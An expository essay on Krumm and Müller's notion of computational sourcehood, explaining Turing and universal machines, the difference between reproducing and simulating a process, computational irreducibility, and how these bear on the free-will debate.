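# Computational sourcehood: how to judge whether a process is the source of its outputs

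## The question and the concepts it needs

A deterministic process has computational sourcehood if other machines can, as a rule, reproduce its outputs only by running a step-by-step copy of it. The physicists Krumm and Müller introduced the term in a 2021 preprint, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, and published a revised version in *Entropy* as *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023). The concept connects a problem in theoretical computer science to the much older philosophical question of whether a person can be the source of her actions if the laws of nature already fix them.

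Suppose someone builds a machine that gives exactly the same outputs as an existing machine for the same inputs. Must the new machine go through a copy of every step the original would take? If so, does that make the original the source of those outputs? The first question is mathematical, and a proof could in principle settle it. The answer to the second does not follow automatically, because one could accept that every reproduction contains a copy and still deny that the original is a source in any sense that matters for freedom.

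### Turing machines and their configurations

The Turing machine, an abstract model of step-by-step computation that Alan Turing published in 1936, gives "every step" an exact meaning. It has a finite number of internal states and one or more tapes. Each tape is a row of cells that hold one symbol each, with a head over one cell at a time. At each step, a table of rules uses the current state and the symbols under the heads to determine which symbols the machine writes, which state it enters and which way each head moves. Nothing else affects the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls this the determinacy condition and contrasts such machines with "choice machines", in which the next state depends on an outside operator's decision.

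According to the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), many other systems of symbol manipulation compute exactly the same functions on the whole numbers as this model. Krumm and Müller expect their results not to depend on the choice of model. They also cite the physicist Seth Lloyd's remark that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, because it can simulate the known laws of physics. The word "process" can therefore cover any computation that runs in definite steps from an input, including a Turing machine and a deterministic model of a brain.

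A small machine is enough to show the main ideas. It has two working states, "even" and "odd", which record whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s. It starts in "even" and reads its input from left to right. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. At the first blank cell after the input, the machine writes 1 on a separate output tape if its state is "odd" and 0 if its state is "even", then stops. On the input 1011, it runs as follows.

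| Steps taken | State | Symbol under the head | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 1 | blank |
| 1 | odd | 0 | blank |
| 2 | odd | 1 | blank |
| 3 | even | 1 | blank |
| 4 | odd | blank | blank |
| 5 | stopped | blank | 1 |

Each row, together with the contents of the input tape and the exact position of the head, describes a configuration, which is the complete state of the machine at one step. Anyone who has the configuration and the table of rules can continue the run without knowing its history. The internal state alone is not enough, because the machine is in "odd" after one, two and four steps, but next it stays in "odd", switches to "even" and stops, respectively. Some authors use the word more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a configuration is only the current state and the scanned symbol, which is enough to pick out the next rule but not to reconstruct the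 rest of the run. Krumm and Müller need the complete version because a copy of a process has to include everything its later steps depend on.

A machine halts when it enters a special final state, and its output is whatever is on the output tape at that point. The odd-even machine halts after five steps. Some machines never halt. For example, a machine that counts upwards on its tape forever has a definite configuration at every step but no final output.

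### Universal machines

The odd-even machine does one job. A universal machine can do the job of any Turing machine whatever, provided that it receives a description of that machine along with the input. If *T* is the machine, *p* its description and *x* the input, then a machine *U* is universal when

*U*(*p*, *x*) = *T*(*x*)

for every machine *T* and every input *x* on which *T* halts. Krumm and Müller add a requirement that the usual definition in algorithmic information theory lacks: an algorithm must be able to recover the states and rules of *T* from *p*. Without it, *p* could be any string that happened to make *U* give the right answers.

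The proof that universal machines exist shows how to build one. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* sketch a version in which *U* reconstructs the rules of *T* from the description, stores them on one part of its tape, and applies them to a representation of *T*'s tape on another part. To simulate the odd-even machine on the input 1011, *U* records the current state, "even", and reads the digit at the marked position, 1. It then finds the stored rule for "even" and 1, which changes the state to "odd" and moves the head right. *U* updates the recorded state, shifts the marker, and starts the cycle again. After five cycles it has the output. A single cycle may take *U* many steps, but at the start of each cycle an observer can read the whole configuration of the odd-even machine from *U*'s tape. Krumm and Müller work through a universal machine from a 1977 textbook by F. Hennie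 and find the same arrangement.

But the equation concerns only outputs. The lecture notes define a universal machine as one that "simulates" every other and derive the equation from that definition. This is harmless in a textbook, where every example works by simulation. But a machine that met the equation by a different method would be just as universal by Krumm and Müller's definition. They find such a method "extremely hard to imagine", except for machines with obvious inefficiencies that *U* could skip, and they conjecture that none exists for a large class of machines. The difficulty of imagining such a method is weak evidence about all possible universal machines, because nobody has described most of them.

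### Reproducing and simulating

One process reproduces another if it gives the same outputs on the same inputs, by any method. It simulates the other if it also passes through an image of each of the other's configurations, in order. The conjecture is about whether, and for which processes, every reproduction is also a simulation.

Several machines could reproduce the odd-even machine, and they differ in how much of it they contain. The crudest looks up its answers in a list. Sixteen entries cover every four-digit input, and the machine can look up 1011 and print 1 without going through anything like the sequence even, odd, odd, even, odd. But no finite list covers inputs of every length, so requiring the same outputs on *all* inputs already rules this method out.

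A machine that keeps a full count of the ones does simulate the original. On 1011 its running total goes 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, and it prints 1 at the end because 3 is odd. Replacing each total with "even" or "odd", while leaving the input tape and head position unchanged, gives the original's configurations in the right order. A map of this kind, from the configurations of the reproducing machine to the configurations they represent, is a read-out function. The counting machine contains a copy of the original even though it holds more information and may need several steps to update a long total where the original needs one.

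A third machine runs to the end of the input first and then applies the odd-even rule from right to left. On 1011 its state goes even, odd, even, even, odd. It prints 1, as the original does, because the order of counting doesn't affect the total. But after two digits its state is "even" where the original's was "odd", and its state never records whether the first two digits contain an odd number of ones. An observer could still work that out from the input tape, but the observer would then be doing the counting. This machine therefore gives the same output as the original on every input but, on any ordinary understanding, does not simulate it.

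The odd-even machine is therefore a poor candidate for computational sourcehood. A designer could take a textbook universal machine and add one special instruction to read the input backwards when given the description of the odd-even machine. The result would still be universal. The designer could do the same for any process whose outputs can come from a properly different method. So a process can have computational sourcehood only if no such method exists, or none that works on more than a few inputs.

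Formal definitions of simulation differ in how closely the two machines' steps must match. Krumm and Müller report that the definitions they know from the literature, including Robin Milner's, match each single step of one machine to a single step of the other. That would exclude Hennie's universal machine, which spends a whole cycle on each simulated step, so they allow the simulating machine to take any number of steps for each step it simulates. *Allocentric Navigation Is Computationally Universal* (2026 preprint) makes the same allowance. It calls the run of steps that stands for one original step a "macro-step" and reserves "lock-step" for the case where every macro-step is a single step.

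### Determinism and the source of an action

Determinism, applied to people, is the thesis that all human actions are consequences of past events and the laws of nature. A Turing machine is a small model of a deterministic world. Its starting configuration corresponds to the past, and its table of rules corresponds to the laws of nature. Given 1011, for example, the odd-even machine can only print 1.

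Philosophers have worried about determinism for two reasons. The first is that it seems to remove the ability to do otherwise. The best-known form of this worry is the consequence argument, which Open Education Alberta's *Existence of Free Will* summarizes: if determinism is true, our actions follow from the past and the laws of nature, so nobody can act differently without changing one or the other, and since nobody can change either, nobody has free will. The second reason concerns sourcehood. Someone who cares little about alternatives may still want to be the source of her decisions, and if they follow from events before her birth, those events can seem to be the real source.

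Computational sourcehood bears on the second worry but not the first. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) explains the established names for the philosophical positions on sourcehood. Source compatibilism is the view that an agent can be the source of her actions even if determinism is true. Its defenders focus on the actual process that leads to the decision and do not require an ability to do otherwise. Source incompatibilism is the view that nobody can be the source of an action that prior causes determine. Its defenders rely mostly on stories about agents controlled by manipulators.

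Source compatibilists disagree about what the actual process must be like. In Buckareff's summary, Harry Frankfurt requires the motives behind an action to fit the agent's higher-order attitudes about which motives should move her. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons. Both conditions concern the agent's psychology, whereas Krumm and Müller's condition depends on what *other* machines would have to contain to give the same outputs.

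Krumm and Müller motivate it with a cook called John, who on some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. A computer that scanned John and his apartment the night before reproduces his choice. The question is whether the computer had to contain some counterpart of the memory. If it could typically reach the answer by unrelated means, then John "may rightly be worried" that his thoughts were dispensable. If every successful reproduction has to include them, there is a case for calling him the source. This case also depends on a premise that they state openly, that John the agent is the collection of functionally relevant structures in his brain and not the particular matter it is made of. Someone who rejects that premise will regard the process in the computer as a copy of John's thinking and see no reason to say that John himself was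 involved.

Krumm and Müller prefer the phrase "free agency" to "free will" because they want to leave aside traits such as being open to moral praise and blame. They use the story of John to motivate a technical question and do not claim to have made the philosophy rigorous. They start with the technical side, reasoning that if nobody can define the idea formally, the philosophical version probably fails as well.

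### Where the question stands

The conjecture remains unproved, and Krumm and Müller have become, if anything, more cautious about it. In the 2021 preprint, they presented several attempts at a formal statement and reported that they could not settle the matter. By 2023 they had turned the title into a question, whether there is "a sensible definition of computational sourcehood", and they reported only a partial answer. Their final formulation relies on a notion of closeness between configurations that they cannot yet define rigorously in general. The immediate task is thus to find a statement precise enough to prove or refute.

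Later work does not appear to have removed it. *Information-Theoretic Concepts in Physics* (Cuffaro and Hartmann, 2025), which introduces the journal issue containing the paper, describes the paper as an examination of what a formal definition would require. The preprint *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) adopts the term but changes its meaning. For Azadi, any algorithm that accurately predicts an agent must preserve the essential features of the agent's internal organisation, which is close to the original idea. But the agent must also draw energy from its environment in "work cycles" and use "organic codes", two notions from theoretical biology. An abstract Turing machine does neither, so a theorem about sourcehood in Azadi's sense would not settle a conjecture about Turing machines.

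The most recent discussion, *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, preprint, 23 September 2026), reviews computational sourcehood among related work and mentions no proof of Krumm and Müller's conjecture. Clech is an incompatibilist about the kind of agency he wants to define. In his view, a process lacks this agency if a complete prior mechanism fixes what it does, even if others cannot avoid simulating it. A proof of the conjecture would not answer this objection, because the processes Krumm and Müller have in mind are deterministic.

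## Telling the source of an output from what is merely hard to predict

Krumm and Müller proposed computational sourcehood because they thought earlier attempts to explain free will with computer science had wrongly focused on how much work it takes to predict what a person will do. They use the full story of John the cook to argue that the time a prediction takes does not matter.

### The computer in the safe

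In a thought experiment by Krumm and Müller, John chooses each morning from thousands of breakfasts, such as a Canadian omelette or pho. They assume for the story that physics is deterministic and computable and proceeds in discrete steps at some microscopic scale. While John is at home for the night, experimenters build a huge machine around his apartment and scan everything inside, including his brain and body, with perfect accuracy. A very powerful computer then calculates from the scan what he will have for breakfast.

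The experimenters do not know how long the calculation will take, so they lock the computer and the data in a safe before it starts. If it finishes before breakfast, they can wait until John has decided on the omelette and then tell him that witnesses saw the result half an hour earlier. If it finishes later, they can invite him to the laboratory and open the safe in front of him. The safe matters most when the result is late, because it ensures that the computer used only data from the night before, not observations of him cooking.

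Whether the prediction arrives at dawn or at noon, the experimenters can conclude that last night's state of the apartment was enough to determine John's breakfast, so this morning's memory of his wife had no effect. Krumm and Müller reject that conclusion, but they point out that a delay makes it no better or worse. John is troubled because someone seems to have reached his decision without something he considers essential to it, and a delay doesn't change that. Krumm and Müller infer that the speed of the prediction is irrelevant to whether he is free.

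In the story, John learns the computer's result only after he has made up his mind, no matter when the computer finishes. Krumm and Müller can therefore accept that an early prediction would be different if John heard it before deciding, because he might defy it, without giving up their point.

Krumm and Müller ask whether every successful calculation must contain correlates of John's thoughts. Finding them in one computer would not be enough, since its designers may have chosen to copy John's brain. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also distinguish this requirement from ordinary causation. The memory was certainly one of the causes of the omelette in John's kitchen, but John also has the impression that nobody could have arrived at the omelette without it.

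### Irreducible computations

*A New Kind of Science* (2002), by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, traces the feeling of freedom to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome substantially faster than by running it. Many processes lack this property. For example, astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without following the gas molecules inside it.

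Wolfram's simplest examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, with a table that gives a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. The tables Wolfram numbers 158 and 30 differ in one entry. A 1 between two other 1s stays 1 under Rule 158 and becomes 0 under Rule 30. Starting from a single 1, they produce the following rows.

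| Row | Rule 158 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11101 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1110011 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 111011101 | 110010001 |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, note that the rows of Rule 158 follow a fixed pattern. Even-numbered rows repeat 1110 and end in 1, while odd-numbered rows begin with 111 and then alternate between 00 and 11. Anyone can therefore write the 2,001 digits of the thousandth row directly, instead of computing about a million digits by applying the rule row by row. Zwirn and Delahaye see no comparable pattern for Rule 30. Wolfram conjectured that most systems allow no such shortcut, but he did not prove it for Rule 30.

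Wolfram suspects that the brain is like Rule 30. Its components follow definite laws, but its overall behaviour corresponds to an irreducible computation, which he calls the "ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". This explanation needs no randomness. He stresses that simple rules can produce behaviour that looks free of rules without outside input.

### Lloyd's two proofs

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, sketches two proofs about decision-makers in general. He treats a decision-maker, or "decider", as a Turing machine that receives the description of a yes-or-no question and either answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or never answers. If deciders and questions are both numbered, *d*(*k*) is decider *d*'s answer to question *k*.

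Lloyd's first result is that no program can predict every decider. If a program *f* could, *f*(*d*, *k*) would always be the answer that *d* will give to *k*, or F if *d* will never answer. He proves the result by adapting Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine for every machine whether it will halt.

1. Because deciders and questions are both numbered, one can ask what decider *k* will answer to question *k*.
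2. Build a contrary decider that receives *k*, runs *f*(*k*, *k*) and does the opposite. It answers 0 if the prediction is 1, and 1 if the prediction is 0 or F.
3. The contrary decider is itself a Turing machine, so it has a number, *c*.
4. Give it question *c*. If *f* predicts 1, it answers 0. If *f* predicts 0 or F, it answers 1. The prediction is wrong in every case, so *f* cannot exist.

This argument lets a decider take forever, but real deciders have deadlines. Lloyd gives each decider *T* steps, where *T* depends on the combined length of its description and the question, and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. His example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain point. With this time limit, a general predictor exists, because it can run any decider until its deadline and see what it has answered. The remaining question is whether a general predictor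 could always finish within the deadline itself.

Suppose that *f* could. Then a contrary decider *g*, with *g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*), could also meet the deadline, if we ignore the small amount of time needed to reverse an answer. So *f* would predict *g* correctly, and *f*(*g*, *g*) would equal *g*(*g*). But we defined *g*(*g*) as NOT *f*(*g*, *g*), so any general method must take longer than *T* for some decisions. Lloyd takes this technique from the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns, who showed that time proportional to *T*² is enough to compute *g*.

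He extends both results to deciders who answer questions about their own future decisions, and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than being oneself. He thinks most people regard themselves as free because they cannot in general know what they will decide without going through a process at least as involved as the decision itself.

The proofs show only that every general method is too slow for *some* decisions. They don't show how common these decisions are or whether any of John's are among them. Krumm and Müller's summary, that predicting an agent "typically" takes longer than the agent does, is also stronger than what Lloyd proved. Lloyd gives a good counterexample from his own life. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length and feel that he might order anything, but his wife always knew he would order the half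 plate of chile rellenos, and he did.

The proofs also limit only the number of steps. A predictor that took *T*² steps and used a method nothing like the decider's reasoning would still satisfy Lloyd's second theorem. Lloyd's further claim that a decider cannot know her decision without "effectively simulating the entire decision making process" therefore goes beyond what he has shown. Krumm and Müller's conjecture is an attempt to make that claim precise.

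### A definition that covers the route

Zwirn and Delahaye had already tried to define irreducibility by the states a computation goes through as well as by its speed. Wolfram had described it as having to go through every earlier state to reach the *n*th, which they found too strict if taken literally. A program could compute the rows of Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back at the end. This would not be a shortcut, even though the program would not produce the true rows along the way. The definition therefore has to allow for computations that follow *approximately* the same path.

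Their solution applies to any function *f* on the whole numbers. For an automaton, *f*(*n*) is the *n*th row. It has three parts:

- An enumerating machine for *f* receives *n* and writes *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, in order, before it reaches *f*(*n*). It is efficient if no other enumerating machine for *f* is faster by more than a constant factor.
- An approximation of an enumerating machine writes other data, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, in the same order. A single auxiliary machine *P* must be able to recover each *f*(*i*) from *r*ᵢ in a time that is negligible compared with the average time that an efficient enumerating machine spends on each value.
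- The function *f* is computationally irreducible if every Turing machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* is an approximation of an enumerating machine for *f*.

The time limit on *P* prevents the main computation from being done in the recovery step. The limit was difficult to set, and Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the definition after a reader, Serge Grigorieff, found a counterexample. The revised definition allows *P* a time proportional to the average. Zwirn argues that with any less time, *P* could not even write out a row of a typical automaton.

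Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if a function is irreducible in this sense, there is no faster way to compute it. By definition, the tape of any machine that computes such a function contains the data *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. One can therefore interrupt the machine as each item appears, let *P* write out the corresponding value of *f*, and then resume. This produces an enumerating machine that takes about as long as the original. No enumerating machine can be substantially faster than an efficient one, so the original machine cannot be either.

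This definition covers every machine that computes *f*, however slow, although Krumm and Müller describe it as being about "efficient" machines. Efficiency matters only in setting the limit on *P*. The definition is therefore closer to computational sourcehood than their summary suggests, but the two differ importantly in what the machines have to output. Suppose that *f*(*n*) is John's breakfast on the *n*th morning. The function is then irreducible if nobody can compute the thousandth breakfast without the 999 before it, but John is worried about what happens within a single morning. If *f*(*n*) is instead the state of his brain after *n* steps, the definition concerns machines that must output complete brain states, whereas the computer in the safe only has to output a breakfast.

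Nobody had proved any particular function irreducible in this sense by the time of Zwirn's paper. In 2011 the candidates included Rule 30, Rule 110, the *n*th prime number and the factorial *n*!. Zwirn has since pointed out a difficulty with the factorial, because a machine can multiply the numbers in any order. It can compute 5! as (2 × 5) × (3 × 4), for example, without producing 3! or 4!. He names two other functions that seem to him good candidates, also without a proof.

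### Trying to outrun small machines

Without proofs, one can still look for shortcuts and see how often they turn up. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, did this for very small Turing machines. They ran all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols, and all 2,985,984 with three states and two symbols, on the inputs 0 to 20. They stopped each run after at most 1,000 steps, so outputs were missing where a machine had not yet halted. They then used a Mathematica function to look for a formula behind the known outputs and fill the gaps with it. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, for example, the function would supply 15.

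The researchers also predicted each machine's running time and use of tape, then checked the predictions by letting the machines run for longer. A prediction counted as successful only if all three sequences were right. Removing mirror-image duplicates left 1,684 three-state cases to test. In the first round, the predictor was wrong in 45 cases and in another 108 failed to supply values that the machines went on to produce. The researchers then extended the runs to two million steps and had the predictor work from the later values of each sequence. They found no shortcut for the remaining eight cases (0.47%). These machines had the largest outputs and the longest runs, and one took 894,481,409 steps to halt.

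For four-state machines, the researchers tested only a sample, although the abstract gives the impression that they tested all of them. They drew 56 million at random and kept those whose first outputs matched a function that a smaller machine also computes. Of these, 30,955 had gaps that seemed worth filling. The predictor failed on 69, giving wrong values for 40 of them. Its success rate was 99.78%, which the paper prints as ".78".

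Shortcuts therefore seem to be common among the smallest machines. But the selection of four-state machines favoured simple functions, and a formula that fits 21 values may fail on the 22nd. The eight failures are also weak evidence for irreducibility, because Zenil and colleagues attribute them to how fast the outputs grow. They also found that the predictor's success could depend on notation. One machine printed alternating 1s and 0s, a pattern that is easy to continue. In decimal, the same outputs are 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42 and so on, and the predictor needed a formula with powers of 2 and −1 to continue them.

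Krumm and Müller expected a universal machine to find a method other than simulation only for "rare exceptions" with obvious inefficiencies. Given this result, the exceptions may well be the majority among machines with two or three states. This does not count against the conjecture for processes as complicated as John's brain, but the conjecture needs a way to exclude simple ones.

### Bringsjord's objection

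Even a proof that human brains are irreducible would not settle whether people have free will. Selmer Bringsjord, whom Krumm and Müller quote, judged Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". He argued that the appearance of free will does not prove that a person's will is free, and Wolfram nowhere says that our decisions are actually free.

Wolfram could reply that he only set out to explain apparent freedom, but some of his remarks go further. He writes that if we could readily predict a system, this would show that definite rules determine its behaviour and that it cannot be free. This makes determination the obstacle to freedom, and an irreducible process is just as determined as a predictable one, even if we find that harder to notice. He also suggests that we hold young children and animals less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated,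 and so less free of their environment and underlying rules. Responsibility is not a matter of appearances, so Bringsjord's objection applies to this suggestion in full.

Lloyd is more careful, and leaves open whether his theorems justify a central feature of free will, as a compatibilist could hold, or explain an illusion, as an incompatibilist could. His "Turing test" asks a decider whether she makes decisions, whether a computer could in principle simulate her reasoning, whether she can model her own behaviour, and whether she can predict her decisions in advance. If she answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last, she is likely to *believe* that she has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, but Lloyd thinks that a smartphone's operating system could pass.

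The later paper *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) accepts the facts about computing time but denies free will. It defines free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing in a deterministic world has. It then uses the fact that computation takes time to explain how a deterministic robot could still "rightly" believe in its own free will. If the same facts are consistent with both accepting and denying free will, they can't be used to settle which position is right.

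Krumm and Müller answer Bringsjord by replacing the question of what observers can find out with the question of what a reproduction must contain. Whether every machine that produces John's outputs must contain a copy of his thinking does not depend on what anyone knows or how long anyone is willing to wait, and if so, that is a fact about the process itself.

The odd-even machine from the previous section shows that a process can be hard to predict without being the source of its outputs. No machine can find its answer substantially faster, because the last unread digit could always change the result, and reading *n* digits takes at least *n* steps. The machine is therefore irreducible by the standard of speed. But a machine that applies the odd-even rule from right to left gives the same answers without simulating the odd-even machine, so the odd-even machine does not have computational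 sourcehood.

The implication does hold in the other direction. A machine that must pass through an image of each of the original's configurations needs at least one step for each, so it cannot finish in fewer steps. It may still finish sooner if it performs each step faster, so the computer in the safe could have a result before breakfast even if it had to reproduce every one of John's thoughts. Lloyd imagines a similar simulation of one's own brain and remarks that it would be "demoralizing" to receive a hard-won decision as a fait accompli. On Krumm and Müller's view, John could be entirely predictable and still be the source of his breakfast choice.

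This only partly answers Bringsjord's objection. A source incompatibilist can accept that sourcehood is more than an appearance and still deny that it amounts to freedom. Krumm and Müller can claim to have named a property that a deterministic agent might actually have and that does not consist in anyone's ignorance.

### Two versions of the conjecture

Krumm and Müller think that many processes have this property. They have stated the conjecture informally in two ways, and the difference lies mainly in the order of "all" and "most". The 2021 version starts from the universal machine:

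*For every universal machine U, and for "most" machines T, U produces T's outputs by some form of step-by-step simulation of T.*

The version of 2023 starts from the processes:

*There is a large class of machines such that, for every T in the class and every universal machine U, U produces T's outputs on most inputs in a way that includes exact copies of T's successive configurations.*

The same difference exists between saying that every teacher in a school knows most of the pupils and saying that every teacher knows the same large group of pupils. The first can be true even if each pupil is unknown to some teacher. This could happen with machines if each universal machine in an endless list had a shortcut for exactly one process, and the process were different for each machine.

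| | Process 1 | Process 2 | Process 3 | Process 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal machine 1 | shortcut | simulates | simulates | simulates |
| Universal machine 2 | simulates | shortcut | simulates | simulates |
| Universal machine 3 | simulates | simulates | shortcut | simulates |
| Universal machine 4 | simulates | simulates | simulates | shortcut |

If the table continues in this way, each universal machine simulates all processes but one, so the 2021 version is true. But for every process, some universal machine does not simulate it. No process therefore belongs to the class that the 2023 version requires, so that version is false.

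Krumm and Müller noted in 2021 that the set of processes a universal machine has to simulate may depend on the machine, so John might meet the condition for many universal machines but perhaps not for all. They thought the conjecture had no chance of being true without this "elbow room", and compared it to Lloyd's remark that one can predict some deciders all of the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all decisions all of the time. But we would learn little about John from a proof, because whether his thoughts were dispensable would depend on which computer the experimenters had put in the safe.

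The 2023 version removes this dependence. If John belongs to the class, any universal computer must copy his thinking on most inputs. This also constrains machines that are not universal. If someone built a device that could only predict John, and did so by means unrelated to his thinking, a designer could add it to a universal machine as a special instruction, and that machine could then predict John without copying his thinking. The 2021 version allows such a device, while the 2023 version rules it out for every member of the class, except perhaps on a minority of inputs.

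Neither version is precise yet. There are infinitely many Turing machines, so "most" has no meaning until someone chooses how to weight them, and "large" also needs a definition. A large class need not contain most machines, so proving the 2023 version would not automatically prove the earlier one.

The phrase "most inputs" also excludes processes that must be simulated on only a minority of inputs. Suppose that John had toast every weekday without thinking and made a real choice only at weekends. A computer could predict most of his breakfasts from the calendar, so John would fall outside the class, even if every computer had to simulate him to get Sunday right. Zwirn considered a similar case, a function that is irreducible at odd numbers and always 1 at even numbers, and called it irreducible but not "strongly" so.

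Krumm and Müller suggest that a process together with a particular input can also be called an instance of computational sourcehood, which would let Sunday count separately. But for any one input, some universal machine stores the answer and prints it without calculation. The inputs that don't require simulation can therefore differ between universal machines, so even the 2023 version cannot guarantee that every possible computer in the safe would have had to take John's wife into account on the morning he made the omelette.

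## Comparing two machines configuration by configuration

In both versions of the conjecture, one machine's run contains a copy of another's, and nobody can prove either version until "contains a copy" has an exact definition. Krumm and Müller start from a clear example, the universal machine in Hennie's textbook, and then look for a definition that also covers other ways of simulating.

### Inside Hennie's universal machine

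Hennie's Turing machines have a single tape that starts at cell 0 and extends infinitely to the right. Whole numbers stand for states and symbols, and 0 is both the initial state and the blank symbol. The head moves left or right at every step. A machine halts if its head runs off the left end of the tape, or if no rule covers its current state and symbol.

A rule consists of five numbers: the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write, the direction (0 for left, 1 for right) and the next state. The rule (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) means "in state 0, on reading 1, write 0, move right and enter state 1". To put rules on a tape, Hennie writes each number *n* as *n* + 1 ones, with a 0 between numbers:

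(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*) → 1ᵃ⁺¹ 0 1ᵇ⁺¹ 0 1ᶜ⁺¹ 0 1ᵈ⁺¹ 0 1ᵉ⁺¹

The rule (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) becomes 1 0 11 0 1 0 11 0 11, or 101101011011 without the spaces. A double 0 separates one rule from the next.

One of Hennie's examples is a machine *T* with six rules, one in each row:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | right | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | 2 |
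| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | left | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | left | 3 |

If *T* starts at the left end of a block of 1s, it erases the first 1, runs to the other end, adds a 1 there and comes back to begin again. The block moves one cell to the right in each round, and *T* never halts. Its description *p* is 94 symbols long. If *T*'s tape begins with 11, the universal machine *U* starts with this tape:

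A 00000000 B *p* 000 C 11011

The letters are markers. Between A and B lies a buffer with enough room for one state and one symbol of *T*. The rules of *T* lie between B and C, and the contents of *T*'s tape follow C in the same code as the rules. *U* then repeats a cycle:

1. It copies the state that follows B and the symbol that follows C into the buffer.
2. It searches the rules for one that begins with this pair. If there is none, *U* halts, as *T* would.
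3. It moves B to the rule it has found.
4. It replaces the symbol after C with the new one and moves C one simulated cell to the left or right. If C would leave the simulated tape, *U* halts.

Before the next cycle, B must advance to the last number of the rule, which names the new state, because that cycle begins by copying the state after B. Krumm and Müller's summary leaves out this move.

In the first cycle, *U* copies 1 (state 0) and 11 (symbol 1) and finds the rule that begins 1011. It replaces the first simulated symbol with a 0, moves C to the second symbol, and moves B to the rule's final 11, which stands for state 1. After seven cycles, the block has moved one cell and *T* is back in state 0.

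| Cycles completed | State of *T* | Tape of *T* | Head over cell | Rule that *U* finds next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1100 | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0100 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | 0100 | 2 | (1, 0, 1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | 2 | 0110 | 3 | (2, 0, 0, 0, 3) |
| 4 | 3 | 0110 | 2 | (3, 1, 1, 0, 3) |
| 5 | 3 | 0110 | 1 | (3, 1, 1, 0, 3) |
| 6 | 3 | 0110 | 0 | (3, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 7 | 0 | 0110 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) |

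An observer who sees only *U*'s tape can recover every row. The buffer contains the state. The number of groups of 1s before C gives the head's position. To find the symbol in a cell, the observer counts groups of 1s from the first 000 and decodes the group for that cell.

Krumm and Müller state this as their Observation 1. Let *C*(*T*, *x*, *t*) be the configuration of *T* after *t* steps on input *x*, and let ⟨*p*, *x*⟩ be the starting tape of *U*. Then there is a "simple" read-out function φ and, for each *T*, an increasing function τ such that

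*C*(*T*, *x*, *t*) = φ(*C*(*U*, ⟨*p*, *x*⟩, τ(*t*))).

An observer can get the configuration of *T* after *t* steps by waiting until *U* has taken τ(*t*) steps and applying φ to what is then on its tape. The same φ works for every machine *T*, but τ depends on *T* because a longer list of rules takes longer to search. The observer doesn't need a formula for τ, because they can see each time *U* returns to the start of its cycle. The argument doesn't use the polynomial bound on *U*'s slowdown relative to *T* that textbooks stress, because Krumm and Müller do not care how long a reproduction takes.

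### Universal machines that do nothing

Hennie's machine does not quite satisfy the equation *U*(*p*, *x*) = *T*(*x*). If *T* halts, *U* stops with a tape that still holds the markers, the buffer and the rules, and *T*'s result is there only in code. The equation that does hold is

*T*(*x*) = ψ(*U*(*p*, *x*)),

where ψ is a function that extracts the result and decodes it. This seems harmless, but the equation cannot serve as a definition of universality without a limit on ψ. Consider the identity machine, which leaves its tape exactly as it finds it. Its output is ⟨*p*, *x*⟩. Now let ψ be the function that takes ⟨*p*, *x*⟩, runs *T* on *x* and returns the result. This ψ is computable, and it makes the equation true for every *T* and *x*. A machine that does nothing would be universal, because all the computing would happen when someone read its output.

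The 2023 paper avoids this by fixing the form of the output so that nobody has to decode it. From this point on, a Turing machine *T* satisfies the following conditions:

- Its states are *Q* = {0, 1, …, *k* − 1}. It starts in state 0 and halts when it enters state *k* − 1.
- It has a read-only input tape, a work tape and an output tape, with the symbols 0, 1 and # (blank).
- Its input *x* is a finite string of 0s and 1s, which starts at cell 0 of the input tape. All other cells are blank, and all heads start at cell 0.
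- At each step, the heads on the input and work tapes each move one cell to the left or right. The machine may also write a 0 or 1 on the output tape, and that head then moves right and can never return.
- If *T* halts, its output *T*(*x*) is the string on the output tape. If it never halts, *T*(*x*) is undefined.

Krumm and Müller compare the work tape to John's brain and the output tape to his observable actions, since he cannot take back a breakfast he has served.

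A machine *U* is universal if every Turing machine *T* has a description *p* such that

*U*(*px*) = *T*(*x*) for every *x*,

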